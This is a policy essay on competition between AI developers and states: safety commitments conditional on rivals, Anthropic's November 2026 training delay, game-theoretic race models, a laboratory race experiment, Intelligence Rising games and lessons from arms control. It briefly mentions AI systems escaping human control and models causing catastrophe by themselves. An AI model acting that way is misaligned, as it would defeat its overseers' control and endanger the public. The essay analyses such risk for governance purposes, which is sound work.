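In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, that says it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI may do this only if it judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

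Relaxing safeguards because a rival lacks them makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than they used to. But if a rival's system has a 10 per cent chance of escaping human control, adding a second system with an independent 10 per cent chance raises the risk of at least one escape to 19 per cent, so the rival's carelessness doesn't justify weaker precautions. And if every developer may be only slightly more careful than the least careful one, that developer sets the standard for the industry.

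Until Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the policy committed the company to keep its models' risks at acceptable levels whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic calls those recommendations the "north star" of its planning, but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

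For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans differ little from what it recommends for all developers. It expects to meet its recommendation on models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, the plans and the recommendation differ in kind. Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment and publish risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody, including the most capable states, could use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic could carry out all these plans and still be unable to make that argument.

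An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. In that appendix, "highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
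| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

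The first row is a written promise to use a lead for safety work, which is what the argument about less careful rivals requires, but it may rarely apply because the leading American companies are so close together. The second row is close to Hobbes's view that people have to perform when others do. The table omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak or impossible to judge from outside. Anthropic has promised nothing specific for that situation. It says that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision to its leaders at the time.

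The rewrite also has a respectable justification besides competition. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a danger threshold would trigger very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that one had. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports this as one of the company's own reasons, and notes that Karnofsky, who wrote the playbook for reducing AI risk, led the work on the new version. A company that can admit a danger without having to stop may describe it more honestly. But the public lost a rule it could rely on to stop Anthropic even if its rivals carried on.

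### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced voluntary steps to which none of the three commitments obviously applied. One was to delay Anthropic's next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend the delay if safety and security haven't improved enough by January.

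Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It combined both steps with the experimental 14-day wait before using new models for AI research.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, but the AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, as Lifland reported. The two figures differ so much because Anthropic delays one training run while the rest of its research continues. The 14-day wait is less effective for a similar reason. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

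| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). These figures aren't independent, because they all come from the AI Futures Project or its model of AI progress, and a mistake in that model could affect several of them. They also assume that developers apply the measures consistently. Still, the differences are large enough to be informative. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.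 Even a 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 50 had been too generous and 85 would have been more accurate.

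The training delay therefore gives the world almost no extra time, but that wasn't its main stated purpose. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to make the next model much harder to steal, they could prevent a disaster without changing when any capability arrives. How much they achieve depends on the security and alignment work, and outsiders can learn very little about that work from the length of the delay.

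Companies can also learn from a small step. Lifland likes the 14-day wait partly because it lets Anthropic practise a method he would want it to use for much longer. Anthropic's staff will have to decide which models count as new and which research counts as improving capabilities, and stop engineers from quietly using the new model. A legislator who wanted a 90-day rule for everyone could learn from their mistakes.

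The delay may also change what rivals believe. In an assurance game, a company that shows it is willing to give something up makes it more reasonable for others to do the same. The signal is convincing because the company loses something by sending it, even if AI progress barely slows. Six weeks without a new model might lose Anthropic a lot of money even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. But rivals have to believe that the loss is real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic has just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. A reply suggests that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. Independent evaluators with access like that of employees, whom Anthropic has already let in, could give rivals better evidence if they were free to publish what they saw.

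### Unconditional, conditional and matching commitments

Amodei's September plan groups its steps by whose agreement they need. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators unconditionally. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need the other companies' agreement and some help from governments, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Global limits would need the agreement of rival states. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic also said in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* that it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

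A conditional promise sometimes achieves more than an unconditional one, though it can look like an excuse. In the version of the first section's two-country game where racing does little damage, if one country holds back whatever happens, its rival gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back, so it accelerates. If the country instead promises to hold back only while its rival does, and the rival believes it, the rival has to choose between 6 for mutual restraint and 5 for a mutual race, so it should hold back. In the version where racing is very damaging, either promise would work, and the unconditional one is simpler because nobody has to watch for the rival's response.

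The conditional promise works only if each side can quickly see what the other is doing. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among customers, safety work and capabilities research, and that an independent auditor check the figures. A company could then promise to cut capabilities research to a given share of its computing power once the auditor confirmed that its rivals had done the same.

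Conditional promises can also fail without anyone breaking them. Two companies that have each promised to pause if the other does can both keep racing indefinitely, unless one pauses first or a rule makes them pause together. Treaties often take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them. Developers could similarly sign a limit that binds all signatories on a fixed date if, say, four of the five leading companies have signed. Requiring every company to sign would let the most reluctant one block the limit. Anthropic's second commitment has this problem, since a single careless competitor can stop it from applying.

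A matching commitment gives a company an option between full compliance and none. Suppose Anthropic kept its 14-day wait whatever happened and promised to match any longer wait that OpenAI adopted, up to 90 days. If OpenAI then waited 30 days, Anthropic would too, so OpenAI would lose little ground to Anthropic by being more careful. Even if OpenAI would never agree to 90 days, both companies could still move from 14 to 30. Other competitors might gain on them both, so the commitment would work better if more companies joined.

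Matching a competitor can strengthen or weaken a company's safeguards. Anthropic's third commitment is to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, while OpenAI's clause lets it move part of the way down towards a competitor's worse one. A company that matched in both directions would end up following whichever rival moved last, so a matching promise needs a minimum that doesn't depend on anyone else. It also needs a good measure, because two companies could both wait 30 days but use the time very differently.

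Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for China to do the same, to gain time and show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have it resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race, while looking for ways to slow China down. If the American lead is six to twelve months, a three-month pause for talks would use up a quarter to a half of it. Washington would therefore need to decide before pausing how long to wait for an answer, and China would need some way to tell that the pause was real.

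## How fixed is the race?

A pause for talks is worthwhile only if talks can change what a rival does. People who think they can't will plan around competition as a given, while those who think they can will try to find and change whatever keeps the competitors racing. Researchers have studied this question with mathematical models, a laboratory experiment and role-playing games, and the history of arms control also offers some evidence.

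### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The teams also feel enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

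If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that is 1 or more. Extra teams make everyone less careful, because a team with many rivals will probably lose and so worries less about winning with an unsafe system. The table applies the model's formulas to a race with *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
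|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% risk of disaster | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

People can influence both the number of teams and the enmity between them. Teams can merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. But reducing the number of teams can make the race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large enough, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race. Reducing the number may also be difficult. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though far fewer have the computing power to lead.

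More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to skip precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader that is far ahead takes every precaution and one that is barely ahead takes almost none. This result may not count against inspections, because each team in the model chooses only once and so can't reward any restraint that inspections reveal. *AI race*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that knowing the result could itself be hazardous, because teams that hear about it may become secretive and find it harder to trust one another.

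*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. Safe developers lose some of their payoff in every round. Unsafe developers avoid this loss and move *s* times as fast, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have gained. Others start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most.

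In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything developers earn along the way. Developers as a group do better if everyone is safe when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work. But safe strategies spread without regulation only when that probability is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent, and regulation helps only between them. Developers are careful anyway above 78 per cent, and forcing them to be careful below 33 per cent delays benefits that are worth the risk. If unsafe work is three times as fast, regulation helps between 67 and 89 per cent. In a long race, safe strategies usually prevail without regulation.

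Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers earn. If a disaster also killed people outside the race, caution would be the better choice for everyone at a probability of disaster far below 33 per cent. Developers who still cared only about their own earnings would not become careful at any lower probability than before, so regulation would help over a much wider range of probabilities.

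*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that watch each other and can speed up, slow down or stop AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the fastest speed at which the companies can develop AI. Whenever the leading company is ahead of the safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

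| Risk of disaster | What the companies can keep doing |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between the two thresholds | Either racing or keeping pace with safety research |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Keeping pace, but not racing without end |

For example, if *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a constant risk of 0.6, the companies could settle into either pattern. If safety research sped up until *g* was three quarters, the thresholds would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the same two companies would no longer race indefinitely. Although better precautions weakened the case for an agreement in the first section's game, faster safety research strengthens it here, because companies that keep pace with the research can move faster and so give up less by not racing.

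Openness also helps in this model, because a company that can keep a new AI model secret for a while can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the rival notices soon enough. The result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' because these companies can respond to what they see. That makes it more relevant to a treaty, which gives both sides time to react.

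Nobody has measured the risks and profits needed to tell which row of the table describes real developers. The companies in the model also care only about their profits, but leaders who cared about everyone else's survival would find restraint easier.

### A race in the laboratory

To see how people behave in such a race, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28, and 44 per cent were South African. Each received £2 and could earn up to £5 more.

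Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 unit each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

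A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum probability, fixed for each group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafely. The three groups differed only in this maximum.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
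| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, but found practically no difference. A separate test of how much people like gambling also did not predict who would be unsafe. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. People in that group were unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a small to moderate effect.

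The payoffs may explain why the threat of a setback made so little difference. In a race of the expected length, nine rounds, two players who always choose the safe option get 59 units each. A player who makes one unsafe choice against such a rival wins by half a step. After allowing for the chance of a setback, that player can expect about 109 units in the first group, 103 in the second and 99 in the third. A single unsafe choice was therefore almost equally tempting in all three groups.

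The opponent's choice in the previous round was a better predictor of unsafe play. In a simple analysis, the odds that a player would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. In more detailed versions, the ratio was 1.8 to 1.9 for a player who had just been safe and was about level in the race. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, the ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

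The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 per cent, which was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). When the analysis left out first-round choices, the increase was 27 per cent and not significant (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since being unsafe is how players get ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these results about rivals and race position as exploratory.

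Laboratory games like this one have other limits. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less safe than they would have been alone. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Participants had a few pounds at stake and could not negotiate, inspect each other or sign agreements. The experiment does suggest that people copy a rival's carelessness, and that participants were more likely to switch to safety after their rival had been safe. If political leaders behave similarly, the race is less fixed than it looks, because what one side does affects what the other does.

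### Role-playing games

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies, mainly American and Chinese, that compete to develop radically transformative AI and can negotiate with each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three main facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. In 39 of those games, at least some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

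Only a few games produced agreements to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and players often broke them. After signing, each team secretly told the facilitator whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial AI resources chose to cheat, although cheating was harder if the players had put more work into verification. Agreements drafted hastily near the end often ended in cyberattacks or fighting. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the winner from finishing. American elections that changed the party in power also tended to disrupt agreements.

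The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and then agreed to a treaty with strict verification. Even then, the facilitators usually rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe. They came to think that an agreement has to guarantee that democratic and non-democratic governments can both keep their independence, and they became more willing to accept China winning the race if that guarantee was in place.

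Some of the racing in these games comes from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments intervened, and they gave teams goals that rewarded power. The three facilitators also helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the lessons. They filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. The games are therefore weak evidence about how often real governments would cheat, but better evidence about what negotiators should expect. For example, players who tried to settle everything in the last few minutes seldom managed it.

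### What makes cooperation easier

Long before the current proposals for a deal, Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Most of these factors also apply to governments.

| Factor | What it means | How someone could strengthen it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side expects the other to cooperate | Let outside evaluators publish what they find |
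| Shared upside | Both gain more from mutual restraint | Guarantee each side a share of the benefits |
| Low exposure | Restraint costs less if the other side cheats | Build defences against a rival's AI |
| Low advantage | Cheating brings smaller gains | Detect violations quickly and penalise them |
| Shared downside | Both lose more if everyone races | Publish good evidence of the dangers |

The factors reinforce one another. If a penalty makes cheating less attractive, each side has more reason to trust the other, and that trust makes restraint more attractive. Distrust can grow in the same way. Askell and colleagues also think cooperation is harder when the leaders are close together, because a small act of cheating can then change who wins.

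They think the most plausible reason competition on speed doesn't ruin safety in every industry is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive. Drug companies, for example, also profit from reaching the market first, but they don't usually skip safety tests. If they are right about the reason, other industries have stayed competitive while reducing what companies can gain by being careless.

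Voluntary rules have a mixed record. The American nuclear industry set up an organisation to inspect power plants and share good practice, and the chemical industry ran a programme called Responsible Care. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor it and impose real penalties.

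Many specialists seem to think fairly ordinary measures would reduce the dangers of competition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. On average, those who rated competitive dynamics put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 per cent if governments and companies carried on as usual. The survey defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to about 7 per cent, one of the largest drops for any of the risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that this need not mean competition is unusually easy to control, since a risk that starts higher has further to fall. They also left the precautions undefined, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

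### The record of real agreements

Rivals have limited dangerous technologies before. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, capped each side at 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lowered the cap to 1,550 deployed warheads, although the two treaties counted warheads differently. It also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, including at the other's missile bases.

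Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which ran out in February 2026. Verification had worked for years, but it couldn't protect the treaty from an unrelated dispute. The inspectors also had an easier job than AI inspectors would, because a missile can't be copied the way software can and its purpose is obvious. *AI 2040* proposes counting chips to recover some of this advantage.

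The nuclear treaties came late as well. The superpowers first limited their strategic weapons in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Supporters of an AI treaty expect to have much less time.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 failed for a different reason: the United States withdrew. Iran had accepted strict limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but a new American president left the deal in 2018. Leaving was easier because the deal had never gone to the Senate as a treaty. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By 2024, American officials thought Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in one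 or two weeks.

Better inspections wouldn't have saved this deal, because the government that left it hadn't caught the other side breaking its limits. The collapse also left Iran closer to a bomb than it was before the deal. Davidson fears a similar outcome for AI, where a failed deal would leave more fuel for a race. Negotiators can't do much about elections, but they can make an agreement harder to leave, for example by writing it into law.

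The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord isn't only about systems that outperform humans. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

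The accord shows that fierce competitors will accept common obligations when a government asks them all at once, which removes much of the worry about being the only one to comply. But these obligations are light, since hiring an auditor doesn't slow a company down. Also, none of the six companies is Chinese. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have little to check the companies against.

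As of early December, neither deadline has passed, so the accord is evidence only of what companies will promise. If all six meet the deadlines and the auditors can publish unwelcome findings, that would be modest evidence that voluntary rules can work. How the government treats a company that misses a deadline would be more informative. If Askell and colleagues are right about the nuclear industry, the accord will probably need a regulator's backing to hold companies to expensive commitments.

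### China's shortage of chips

An agreement between the United States and China would also have to account for a large gap in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

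The figure compares two sites, not two countries, and it is weak evidence of how good each country's models are. A country with fewer chips can make up some of the difference by improving its algorithms, copying published methods or stealing unpublished ones.

A large gap should make a deal easier in some ways. It would give China a reason to accept an enforced tie. Inspectors would have fewer Chinese chips to find, and a small hidden stockpile would be less likely to let China overtake the American projects. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far ahead can also be careful without losing the race.

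But the leader has more to give up in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, because it has to wait while its rival catches up. If *β* is 1, a lead of 0.1 makes the leader's current profits about 11 per cent higher than in a tie, while a lead of 1 makes them 2.7 times as high. Washington might likewise be reluctant to accept any deal that let China catch up. Beijing might refuse a deal that froze the gap, and it might rely more on secret algorithmic research, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than a data centre.

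Expectations about the gap could matter more than its present size. If both governments expect it to close, Washington has a reason to sign while it still has something to offer, and Beijing has a reason to wait for better terms. If both expect it to widen, the incentives reverse. A deal is probably easiest when neither side expects to gain by waiting. American export controls can therefore help or hurt the chances of a deal, depending on whether Beijing concludes that it will stay behind or only that it should build its own chips faster.

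### Assumptions that make themselves true

Planners' own assumptions can affect the outcome. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even before a race begins. If leaders keep telling the public that whoever wins will dominate the world, rivals have reason to fear them and companies have an excuse to cut corners on safety. Racing also encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, and secrecy makes it easier for each side to assume the worst about the other.

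The United States had an experience like this during the Cold War. In the late 1950s, politicians warned of a "missile gap", and in some forecasts the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own forces in the following years.

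Assuming that a rival will cooperate can be just as dangerous. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme despite American restraint. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and Moscow admitted to it only in 1992.

The Americans were too suspicious about Soviet missiles and too trusting about Soviet laboratories, and both times they couldn't see what the other side was doing. Better evidence corrected the missile estimate, but only after fear had shaped policy, and nobody had the right to inspect the laboratories. Both cases are a reason to build verification before deciding how much to trust anyone.

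Companies may race because of what they expect of each other, but how much those expectations matter depends on how much trust there is already. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which each of two companies wants to stop if the other does, but worries that its rival may be the type that never stops. If trust is low, both companies race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, companies that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. In between, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.

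Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest in that middle range of trust, where a change in expectations could be enough to start or prevent a race. When trust is very low, friendlier language won't help by itself, and companies need real evidence about their rivals. Faster detection usually provides that evidence. But in the middle range, each company may also use faster detection to wait until it has seen the other stop. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore make an early stop less likely, while a larger one makes it more likely.

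Spending figures alone aren't enough to tell whether a rival is frightened or ambitious. If China builds more data centres after the United States does, it may be reacting to the Americans, or both countries may be reacting to the same advances in AI. The order of events is more informative, because a frightened rival should slow down after it sees credible restraint and speed up after a threat, while an ambitious one should keep going in both cases, or go faster when the other side slows. Small steps such as Anthropic's six-week delay are unlikely to show which motive a rival has, because it could reasonably ignore them.

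An offer of mutual inspections would be a better test of whether a rival is racing out of fear. A frightened government has much to gain from seeing inside its rival's data centres, while one that plans to cheat would prefer a promise without inspectors. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is racing out of fear rather than ambition. It also thinks a frightened Beijing would have a 60 per cent chance of accepting inspections, and an ambitious one a 10 per cent chance. If Beijing accepts, Washington should raise its estimate that Beijing is frightened to about 86 per cent. If Beijing refuses, Washington should lower it only to about 31 per cent, because a frightened government may also worry that inspectors are spies.

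The probabilities are invented, but real negotiators could improve the test by making the offer of inspections easier for a frightened government to accept. They could begin with one data centre, let each side choose the equipment, and protect commercial secrets. If Beijing still refused, that would be stronger evidence of ambition rather than fear. Washington would have to accept the same inspections, and Beijing could learn just as much from an American refusal.
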